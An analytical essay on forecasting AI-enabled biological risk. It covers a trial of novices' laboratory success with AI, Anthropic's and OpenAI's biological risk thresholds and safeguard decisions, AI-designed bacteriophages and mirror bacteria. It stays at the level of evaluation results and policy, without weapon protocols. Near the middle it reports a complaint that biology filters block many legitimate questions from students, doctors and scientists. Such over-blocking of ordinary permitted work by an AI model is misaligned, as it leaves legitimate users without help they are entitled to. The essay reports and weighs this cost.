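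The ranking is also statistically weak. When the institute compared virologists' forecasts with everyone else's, the p-values were 0.065 for the AI group's success rate and 0.179 for the internet group's. For superforecasters against all the experts, they were 0.239 and 0.727. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05. When the institute repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, the three groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the draws.

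Even a firm ranking would be based on a single trial with a low success rate, which favors anyone who tends to forecast low. The institute scored people on 12 questions about the trial. Ten of the 15 most accurate forecasters were superforecasters, who made up only 39% of the sample, and none of the 15 was a virologist. But 12 questions about one experiment are much less informative than 12 questions about different experiments, because someone who overestimated the participants would get most of them wrong.

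### From 0.3% to 0.2%

The institute also asked the forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, it told them the results of the trial and asked again. The median estimate among the 65 people who replied fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

By the institute's own counts, 26 of the 65 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. This contradicts its summary, which says that most lowered them slightly. Of the 15 who had predicted the trial best, six lowered their estimates, and that group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The trial may not explain all of these changes, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then. That may also be why they agreed more closely in the second survey.

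Why did such a surprising result change so little? The forecasters' answers to some hypothetical questions suggest a reason. The institute asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median forecast for an outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. It was 0.7% if 25% succeeded, and 1.3% if half did. A straight line through the first two points gives

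$$\text{risk} \approx 0.2\% + 0.02 \times (\text{success rate})$$

and so leaves a risk of 0.2% even if no beginner succeeds. Medians from a group don't have to follow any one person's reasoning, so this is only a rough guide. But it fits an event that includes laboratory accidents, and attacks by states or trained scientists, none of which depends much on what AI can do for beginners. If about two-thirds of the risk comes from those sources, then even proof that AI is useless to beginners could remove only the other third.

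The forecasters expected slow progress. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, close to the 5% observed in 2025, and 11% in 2030. Most had lowered these forecasts after seeing the 2025 result, which they had expected to be 27%.

That is a sensible way to treat a quantity that changes slowly, but not one that changes as fast as AI test scores. Nobody yet knows how fast this quantity changes, because a single trial can't show a trend.

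### Two errors and the missing 1.5%

Forecasters have now been wrong about AI and biology in opposite directions. AI matched the test scores of top virologists years before most of the earlier panel had expected. The 77 people in the later survey then greatly overestimated how much models of that generation would help beginners in practice.

A person who made both errors could still have reached a reasonable estimate of the risk, because expecting the score to come late lowers a forecast for 2028, while expecting a high score to mean a great deal of practical help raises it. Correcting only one of the errors can skew the estimate. Someone who learns only that AI passed the test early will move towards the earlier panel's 1.5%. If they instead learn only that beginners got little help in 2025, they may forget how fast the models have improved and set the risk too low.

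The later group estimated a 0.3% probability after the condition for the earlier panel's 1.5% estimate had come true, though some of the later group may not have known that it had. Their definition of the event was broader because it also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage but kill fewer than 100,000 people. A broader definition cannot lower the probability, so the gap would be at least fivefold if both groups had used the same definition.

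The two surveys had different respondents, and a more worried group would naturally give higher numbers. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when asked nearly the same question.

| What forecasters had to suppose | Earlier panel's experts | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| No particular AI result | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the written test | 1.5% | Already true when they gave 0.3% |
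| About half of beginners succeed in the laboratory with AI | 1.25% | 1.3% |

The tasks in the last row weren't identical, and neither were the events, but if the later group were simply less worried about biology, it should have given a much lower figure there too. More likely, the earlier panel assumed that a model with a high test score would give a lot of practical help. The trial found that about 5% of beginners could do the core tasks with such a model. For anyone who reasoned as the panel did, this removes most of the reason to raise the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, at least for the models of mid-2025.

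Hypothetical questions may also inflate the answers. When the later group first put the outbreak risk at 0.3%, its median forecast was that 27% of AI users in the trial would succeed. Yet when asked to suppose a 25% success rate in 2026, it put the risk at 0.7%. The estimate may have risen because a jump from 5% to 25% in a year would signal very rapid progress. But people may also raise their estimates whenever someone describes a worrying scenario to them, in which case the 1.5% was partly a product of the question.

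### Bad advice, short deadlines and missing experts

The most serious objection to taking reassurance from the trial is that its models are out of date and made mistakes that newer ones don't. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at a part of the cloning task in which people choose materials and a method on a computer before doing any work by hand.

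Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 AI users who, the original analysis suggested, had chosen correctly had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who requested anything, 33 used the right materials, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count of 12 out of 56, which had made practical skill look like the bottleneck.

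Some of the failures that looked like clumsiness therefore began with bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 AI users would have completed the task, twice the actual number. Doubling the success rate on one core task would at most roughly double the rate for all three, from 5% to about 10%, if the tasks were independent. That would bring the 2026 result close to what forecasters expected for 2030, but the estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been better at everything else.

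Participants' inexperience with AI may also help explain the low success rate. They had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though pictures can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, acknowledges in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in real use. People take time to learn how to use a model, and other developers take months to build tools around it. However, heavier AI users in the trial weren't significantly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. That comparison is too imprecise to be strong evidence, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

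A determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks of half-days, and the AI group's lead on the intermediate steps suggests that some of its members might have finished with more time. More time would surely have raised the success rates of both the AI and internet groups, without necessarily widening the gap between them. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack, because participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory, combine the separate tasks into one project or work in secret.

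The trial tested novices, so it can't answer the objection that AI may help trained biologists more. Trained biologists can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next, and they start much closer to being dangerous. Righetti accepts that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, though he thinks it holds lessons for others. He agrees that many of those need their own studies, for example of whether AI helps teams of experts with new designs. Such studies are harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. Until someone tests experts in the lab, a low result for novices is weak evidence about experts.

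### What later studies have found

Studies of written and computer-based work report much larger effects. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, says that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as likely.

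Transformer also quotes the institute as having found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to models. This need not contradict Active Site's result, because novices succeeded in that trial too, some with AI and some without. Measuring uplift requires knowing how many would have succeeded without AI.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It cites a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. A larger benefit on digital tasks is plausible because the model can do nearly all of such a task itself.

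Newer models haven't made beginners reliable even at planning laboratory work, at least in a short session. In November 2026, Reflection AI reported a trial in which 20 novices had five hours to plan a dangerous laboratory task. Half used its own model, Beam, and half used a rival, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The trial can't measure uplift because it had no group limited to the internet, and Reflection AI says the result is not statistically significant.

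*Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes another exercise done on paper. Participants with that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for the later Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Errors were lowest with the newest model but rose between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the three averages don't show a consistent trend.

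No results from a laboratory trial with 2026 models appear to be public yet, but Active Site's job advertisements suggest it has been running one. One advertisement, *Summer Humanities Fellow*, sought people with under two weeks of laboratory experience for eight weeks from 26 June 2026. Another, *Research Protocol Technician*, offered a second round from 24 September to 20 November. Active Site told applicants they would work "with or without an AI", which suggests another comparison between two groups. A project description on the website of MATS, a research training programme, also mentions Active Site's "2026 study" and proposes using the data to estimate how participants would have done with a different model.

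Evidence from laboratory trials will always lag behind the models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti wants a new trial every six months, with the faster written tests in between.

The next result may not settle whether the forecasters were right to expect slow progress. Even if the true success rate with AI is the 7% they predicted for 2026, a group of 77 people would usually produce a rate between 3% and 13%, a range that also includes their forecast for 2030. A rate of 25% would be well outside that range, and the forecasters have said it would more than double their estimate of the risk.

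## AI developers' biological risk thresholds

Before each release, an AI developer has to judge whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and it can't run a laboratory trial like Active Site's every time. This judgement is a forecast even if it contains no probability. Anthropic and OpenAI make the judgement by comparing the model with thresholds they wrote in advance. In 2025, each company put stronger safeguards on a new model without definitive evidence that it had crossed a threshold.

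### Who gets help, and with what

Each company has a lower threshold for help to beginners and a higher one for help with new kinds of weapon.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1, similar to its earlier CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a known chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
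| OpenAI's "High" | Novices | Cause severe biological harm |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop a new weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI's "Critical" | Experts | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |

The definitions of the lower thresholds depend on the words "significantly" and "meaningfully", and neither company quantifies either one. Two people could agree that a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 2% and still disagree about whether it has reached the threshold.

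Developers can still release a model that crosses a threshold. At Anthropic, crossing the lower threshold triggers a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Filters scan users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Other measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### Two precautions in 2025

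Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company was still evaluating the model and had not determined whether it needed them. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some proxy tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic noted that a model's status takes longer to determine as it gets closer to the threshold.

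Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required the stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic also wanted to practice running the protections before they became necessary, and said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older, weaker standard.

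In one of the tests behind the decision, people wrote plans for an attack. Those with access to Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, below the fivefold gain that Anthropic had set as its level of concern. Critics pointed out that the group without the model had scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would have required a score of 125%. Unless the scale went above 100%, no model could have reached that level, so a result below it was not reassuring.

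OpenAI made a similar decision in July for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out long tasks. The company treated the launch as High, although it said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the system's tests and safeguards, that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The written tests gave mixed results.

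| Test | ChatGPT agent | Human scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models | Average of 40% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory instructions | Best of the models tested, but below 42% | 42% for the median expert, 54% for experts' consensus answers |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Between 63% and 80% | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for consensus answers |

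The seven experts OpenAI invited to try the system thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They expected beginners to need practical skills it couldn't supply, and found errors that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

An outside review of the *ChatGPT Agent* system card concluded that the system performed about as well as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not classed as High. OpenAI's assessment had therefore changed more than the measured ability. The company argued that recent improvements each looked minor but together could bring a model to the High threshold. This is a good argument, because a company that waits for one release to look clearly different from the last may never act. But the same improvements were already accumulating in o3 three months earlier, and the argument doesn't explain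 why July was the right time.

NTI's *Risky Business* called OpenAI's High classification of the system a significant step. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that he couldn't say for sure that the system could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also classified GPT-5 as High, in almost the same words.

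### From a test result to expected deaths

None of these scores measures risk by itself. Righetti's report estimating the danger from lone attackers shows what is needed to link a score to risk. He first specifies an actor, an individual or very small group that wants to start an epidemic. He then identifies three barriers that now make success unlikely: knowing which pathogen could cause an epidemic, having the laboratory skill, and planning the operation without being stopped.

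He specifies results that would show the second and third barriers falling. One is a randomised trial finding that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to do the necessary laboratory work. The other is a panel of experts judging AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. Both tests measure what people can do with a model's help, and a model can clearly fail them.

If a model passed both, Righetti estimates that expected deaths from lone attackers would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year without further safeguards. He values the extra harm at roughly $100 billion, enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. His reviewers' median estimates rise only from 2,000 to 8,000. At the same value per death, that is about $50 billion, below the $100 billion threshold. A twofold disagreement is small in this field, but here it would determine whether the model meets OpenAI's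 threshold for severe harm.

The models of mid-2025 had probably not crossed the threshold by the first of these standards. In Active Site's trial of beginners, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI than without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, which excludes a ten-point gain. However, the trial's tasks were only a partial substitute for the ones Righetti has in mind, and its eight weeks may have been too short. Neither company had the result when it made its decision.

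A trial also measures only one of the groups in the model. Righetti assumes that when the share of science graduates who are capable rises from 1% to 11%, the capable share of laboratory biologists with doctorates doubles from 20% to 40%, and that of everyone else in his model rises from 0.1% to 1%. These assumptions matter because the last group is large. One per cent of his 200 million people without a science degree is 2 million people, the same number as 10% of his 20 million science graduates.

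The best evidence about willingness to attack may be what developers see on their own systems. Righetti's baseline figures imply that about 2.6 people a year worldwide would try to make a virus for an attack, if people who lack the ability are as willing as those who have it. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of misuse. That count is compatible with an average of about two to twelve cases over the same period, before allowing for cases the company missed. If Anthropic detects half of all misuse, the true number is about ten, and if it detects 1%, about 500. A larger count next year might only mean better detection. The cases would also be relevant to Righetti's figure only if the people involved meant to start an epidemic, and a developer can't see what users would have gone on to do after typing their requests.

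### When a possibility is enough

A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can still decide what to do. Let p be the chance that it has crossed, H the extra harm per year if it has and nobody adds safeguards, e the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C their yearly cost. Safeguards are worth having if

$$p \times e \times H > C$$

If H is $100 billion, Righetti's figure, and safeguards cost $1 billion a year and prevent half the harm, they are worth having when p is above 2%. A developer that can't get its estimate of p below 2% should therefore act, even if it is far from having proof. This is the best defence of what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025.

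The weakest estimate in that calculation is e. Safeguards on one model prevent little harm if an attacker can switch to another that is nearly as good, and open models already outscore experts on written virology questions. If most attackers switched and safeguards therefore prevented only 5% of the harm, p would have to exceed 20%. If safeguards prevented only 0.5%, no probability would be high enough. The case for one company's precautions is therefore stronger when its competitors take similar ones.

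Besides costing money to run, the filters sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic acknowledged that this would happen, and the problem has grown since then. A newsletter review of Anthropic's June 2026 release, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. Most people who ask such questions are students, doctors and scientists. As a model becomes more useful to biologists, they lose more from each interruption, but the same improvement also makes the model more dangerous.

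The rule also includes harm to everyone, while the developer pays most of the cost. A company that counted only its own losses would need a much higher p before it acted.

Another reason to start with safeguards is that a company can remove them later. If Opus 4 had proved harmless, the precaution would have used some computing power and annoyed some customers. But if the model had been dangerous and Anthropic had released it without safeguards, withdrawing it after an attack would have been too late. Removing safeguards later is an option only if the company eventually finds out whether the model is dangerous, and by 2026 Anthropic still hadn't found out for its much stronger models.

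### Judgements in 2026

Anthropic replaced much of its policy in February 2026. A summary of its next system card, *Section 2*, describes a shift from determining whether a model has crossed each threshold towards assessing overall risk. Since then, the company has treated successive models as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

| Release in 2026 | CB-1, known weapons | CB-2, new weapons |
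|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but "near the border" |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, September | Judged to have crossed | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, September | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
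| Claude Haiku 5.5, October | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |

As late as June, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1. By September, it wrote more firmly that Mythos 5.1 had the capability. In May 2025, only Anthropic's most capable model had the protections, but according to Anthropic (2026), its small, fast model, Haiku 5.5, now has them too.

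The harder decision in June was whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, and Fable 5 is the public version of the same model, with extra filters. The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise about protecting a crop from disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked for 16 hours with an expert in using AI. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

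Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but all six teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the advantage would have been without it. Six teams is also a very small sample. If specialists and non-specialists were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

However, experts found that the model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, and that it carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them. Five teams used it to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan they produced had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether any of the model's designs would work.

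Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise but could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and "materially increase their chances of success". The company called the risk from new weapons low, "but higher than for any previous model".

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the company's 2025 rule, which required the next level of protection unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Mythos 5 was near the threshold, so it would have needed the higher level under that rule.

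In response to its doubts, Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology research, and it uses the broader safeguards for Opus 5.5 as well. But it kept its existing security level, and said that a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting access to the unfiltered model. Anthropic found that the threshold for experts and new weapons had not been crossed, although doubt had led it to treat the threshold for beginners and known weapons as crossed.

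The threshold's wording had also changed by then. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks company policies, records that CB-2 used to cover models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now covers only models that can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that materially improves an expert team's chances would seem to qualify under the older wording.

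The later judgements in the table depend partly on the earlier ones. Anthropic reasoned that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 don't reach CB-2 because more capable models don't. This reasoning saves testing and is sound if the capability ranking is right, but a mistake about the strongest model carries over to all the weaker ones. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's biological abilities.

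### What happens when models outgrow the tests

Developers rely on small human exercises because many of the written tests have become too easy for models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models first matched experts with doctorates on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024, and had since exceeded them by up to 60%. On troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the best models were up to 90% better than the experts.

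The percentage by which a model can outperform experts is limited by the experts' own score. A perfect model does 100% better than experts who score 50%, but only 25% better than experts who score 80%. A lead of 90% is possible only if the experts scored below 53%. A trendline of these leads must flatten as models approach perfect scores, even if the models are improving as fast as before.

A raw score flattens for the same reason. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test, and each new version doubles the odds of a correct answer. The scores would be 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The gains shrink from 17 points to 5, even though the odds double each time. Extending the first gain in a straight line would soon predict a score above 100%. Someone who looked only at the last two scores might conclude that progress was stopping.

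When a test is nearly saturated, small differences in style can outweigh differences in ability. On one long written virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, down from 0.81 for Mythos Preview and below the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic had defined as notable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers were shorter than those of Opus 4.7, an earlier high scorer, and often left out small steps that earned marks. It judged that Mythos 5 had improved significantly overall, although a forecaster with only the test scores would have concluded that the model had become less capable.

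Saturated tests can still show that an ability exists, but they no longer measure how fast it is growing. They also matter less and less in deciding how to classify a model. Anthropic said it would have classed Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default without compelling evidence to the contrary, so a few points' difference on a written test could hardly have changed the classification.

### A forecast for late 2025

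Soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, one forecaster used the two companies' published tests to estimate when AI would reach each capability. The median dates were late 2025 for substantial help to novices with known weapons (equivalent to CBRN-3 and High), late 2026 for help to experts with new threats, and early 2028 for help to novices with new threats.

Whether the first forecast was right depends on the standard used. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted safeguards for this capability before the forecast appeared, so the predicted date was too late if the standard is when developers took precautions. The forecaster knew about those decisions and evidently meant the capability itself. In April 2026, Anthropic first said the threshold had probably been crossed, and it said so more firmly in September, which would make the forecast between four and nine months early. Judged by what beginners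 achieve in a laboratory, the models of mid-2025 had not crossed the threshold, and nobody has published a comparable trial of later models.

Even with an agreed judge, a single median date would be almost impossible to score. It gives the event a 50% chance of happening by then, so its Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens, the same as for a forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50%. Adding dates for a 10% and a 90% chance would have made the forecast much more informative, because a narrow range can turn out to be wrong.

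The forecast for late 2026 is not yet due. Its reasoning is weaker because it relied partly on the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The forecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably by around December 2026, and assumed that a system able to do that could also help experts develop new biological threats. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 gives reason to doubt that assumption. The weaknesses that counted most against the model were in originality and strategic judgement, which task length might not measure.

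### The complaint about thin evidence

Critics with opposing views of the risk agree that these decisions rest on too little evidence. A newsletter review of an earlier release, *Claude Opus 4.6*, accepted that ASL-3 had been right for that model but said Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed with it but objected that it depended on the subjective opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. People who think the danger is exaggerated can make the same complaint, since the evidence that beginners benefit is no stronger than the evidence that experts don't.

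The developers reply that better evidence would arrive too late. Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones it tested. Anthropic adds that strong test results often fail to carry over to real work, so more of the same tests would not settle the question. The decision rule supports the developers up to a point, because thin evidence is enough to justify acting if safeguards impose little burden and the possible harm is large.

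Concluding that a model has *not* crossed CB-2 requires showing that p is low, and a handful of experts and six teams are too few to show that. The time pressure also doesn't explain the lack of outside review, because Anthropic gives outside testers early access for other risks, including autonomy and cyberattacks.

The developers could also make their forecasts easier to check. A risk described as "low, but higher than for any previous model" could be 0.01% or 1% a year, and no outcome could show the description to be wrong. Before each release, a company could instead publish its probability that an independent trial would find a ten-percentage-point gain in beginners' success rates. Anyone could then score the forecast once the trial was complete, without waiting for a catastrophe.

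## AI-designed viruses and mirror bacteria

Forecasters can project a test score or a price from its past values. When nobody has a capability yet, there are no past values, so forecasters have to judge from other evidence whether it will arrive in one year or in thirty. In March 2025, a committee of the US National Academies wrote that no AI tool could design a new virus. Six months later, researchers reported AI-designed viruses that worked, though only in bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules. They estimated that such bacteria were at least a decade away, and nobody is known to have made one since.

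### What the committee wrote

According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), none of the AI tools available to biologists "currently possesses the capability to design a virus de novo", and the committee knew of no datasets that could train a tool to do so. The committee thought AI tools could already design toxins, but that these would probably cause only local harm. It thought virus design was the AI ability that would add most to the risk of an epidemic.

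The National Academies committee wrote that designing a replicating virus from the bottom up with protein-design models was "far beyond the capabilities of existing tools". The committee reasoned that a designer would have to predict how a virus spreads and causes disease. These traits depend on many interactions between virus and host, and researchers have little reliable data linking these traits to genetic sequences. Someone would then have to make and test the virus, a bottleneck that better software doesn't remove.

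### Sixteen viruses that infect bacteria

On 17 September 2025, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute posted a preprint about whole virus genomes written by AI. According to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, 16 of the viruses could attack the bacterium *E. coli* in laboratory dishes. Such viruses, called bacteriophages or phages, infect only bacteria. The AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learn patterns in genetic sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text.

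The team made and tested 285 designs, and about one in 18 worked. Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature* reports that the researchers excluded viruses known to infect humans, animals or plants from the training data. They hope to use such phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. A mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to a natural phage.

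The results appeared in *Science* on 6 August 2026 in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues. The paper has the same lead authors as the preprint and the same count of 16 phages, so it appears to be the same experiment after peer review. Even so, in October 2026 the host of RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) said scientists had achieved the result "earlier this year". Dating the capability from the journal paper would suggest that it arrived almost 17 months after the committee's report, when it took six.

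The new phages are more than 90% similar to known ones, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*. The experiment doesn't show that AI can design a virus that infects people, or that it can predict how such a virus would spread or how ill it would make them.

It is also unclear how much of the success was due to AI. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, admired the laboratory work but objected that the team had not compared its models with simpler baselines. Unlike Active Site's trial of beginners, the phage experiment had no comparison group. If a simpler method had also produced 285 altered phages, AI would have roughly tripled the success rate if five of those had worked, but added almost nothing if 15 had.

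### Was the committee wrong?

Whether the committee's sentence was still true after King and colleagues' experiment depends on what "de novo" means. Elsewhere in the report, the committee uses the term for design without an existing example to work from. By that definition the sentence was still true, because King and colleagues used a well-studied phage as their template. Even in October 2026, Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, wrote that AI tools "cannot invent novel viruses from whole cloth" (*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026).

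But most people would have learned of the finding from the press release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), which said that no tool could design "a completely new virus" and also used the phrase "a novel virus". As those words are ordinarily understood, the statement was out of date within six months. The claim about data was also doubtful, since the team had about 14,000 existing phage genomes to train its models on.

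The committee may already have been wrong when it published its report. In the preprint *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues wrote that the ability of such models to produce working genomes had "remained untested". Six months is a short time to design, make and test hundreds of genomes, so the work was probably under way when the report came out. "No tool can do this" and "nobody has shown a tool doing this" describe the same public evidence but support different forecasts, because an untested ability can appear as soon as somebody runs the experiment, without the further research that a missing one would need.

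The committee deliberately made no forecast about speed. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies watch for certain developments and reassess the risk when one occurs, without having to predict when it will. In one of its examples, an AI model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" should prompt an assessment of the risk of bioweapons.

Whether that has happened depends on whether "predictably" applies to single designs or to batches. At a success rate of 16 in 285, a single design has about a 6% chance of working, but a batch of 52 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one that works. A numerical trigger, such as one working design in ten, would have avoided this ambiguity.

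So the committee's statement, taken strictly, was right about March 2025, but "currently" was not a forecast of how long it would stay true. The phages do not contradict the committee's narrower conclusion that AI tools could not be used to design and build agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential". The obstacles it described mostly concern disease in people, and barely apply to viruses that researchers can test on bacteria in a dish. Someone who took those obstacles seriously could have expected the phage experiment to succeed, so its success is only weak evidence against them. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that a whole genome is too complex for AI to write.

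Kaelber thinks the nearer danger is AI that helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. To show how fast design tools are improving, he notes that about one in a thousand designs for proteins that bind to a chosen target worked in 2022, compared with half in 2025. For whole genomes, the only published success rate is 16 in 285, which isn't enough to establish a trend. These tools are also specialised biological models rather than chatbots, so the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI set for help with new weapons don't cover them.

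### A warning at least a decade early

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. In a mirror bacterium, every chiral molecule would have the opposite handedness.

*Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article published in *Science* in December 2024, warned that mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous. Animals and plants have similar immune defences, which rely on the shapes of molecules to recognise invaders and might not recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, explains that a mirror bacterium might therefore be deadly without producing any toxin, because it could feed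 on its host and grow with little to stop it.

The article's 38 authors included people who had wanted to make such organisms. Its lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large US grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) quotes the group as "initially skeptical" of the danger and later "deeply concerned". Several of its authors were arguing against their own projects, which is some evidence in the warning's favour.

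They estimated that the capability was likely at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, put it at 10 to 30 years away. That lead time is part of the case for acting early, because a project is easiest to stop before anyone has funded it or built a career on it. Waiting for proof could also be fatal, because containment might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds, as Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports from a RAND study.

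### Doubts about the danger, and reasons to continue

Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so the argument for harm rests on what researchers know about its parts and about ordinary bacteria. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. British government advisers have pointed out that mirror molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from the news site KZ24. If either handicap is large enough, the organism might die out in the wild.

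The decisive test of whether mirror bacteria are dangerous would be to create them, which is the step to be avoided. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, a paper about detecting mirror organisms, quotes notes from a meeting that the UK Government Office for Science held in January 2025: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being." Researchers can still test parts of the argument with mirror molecules, for example by measuring whether immune cells respond to them. Such tests could weaken the case for danger, but they couldn't show that a whole organism was safe. A rule against creating mirror bacteria until there is convincing evidence of their safety may therefore be close to a permanent ban.

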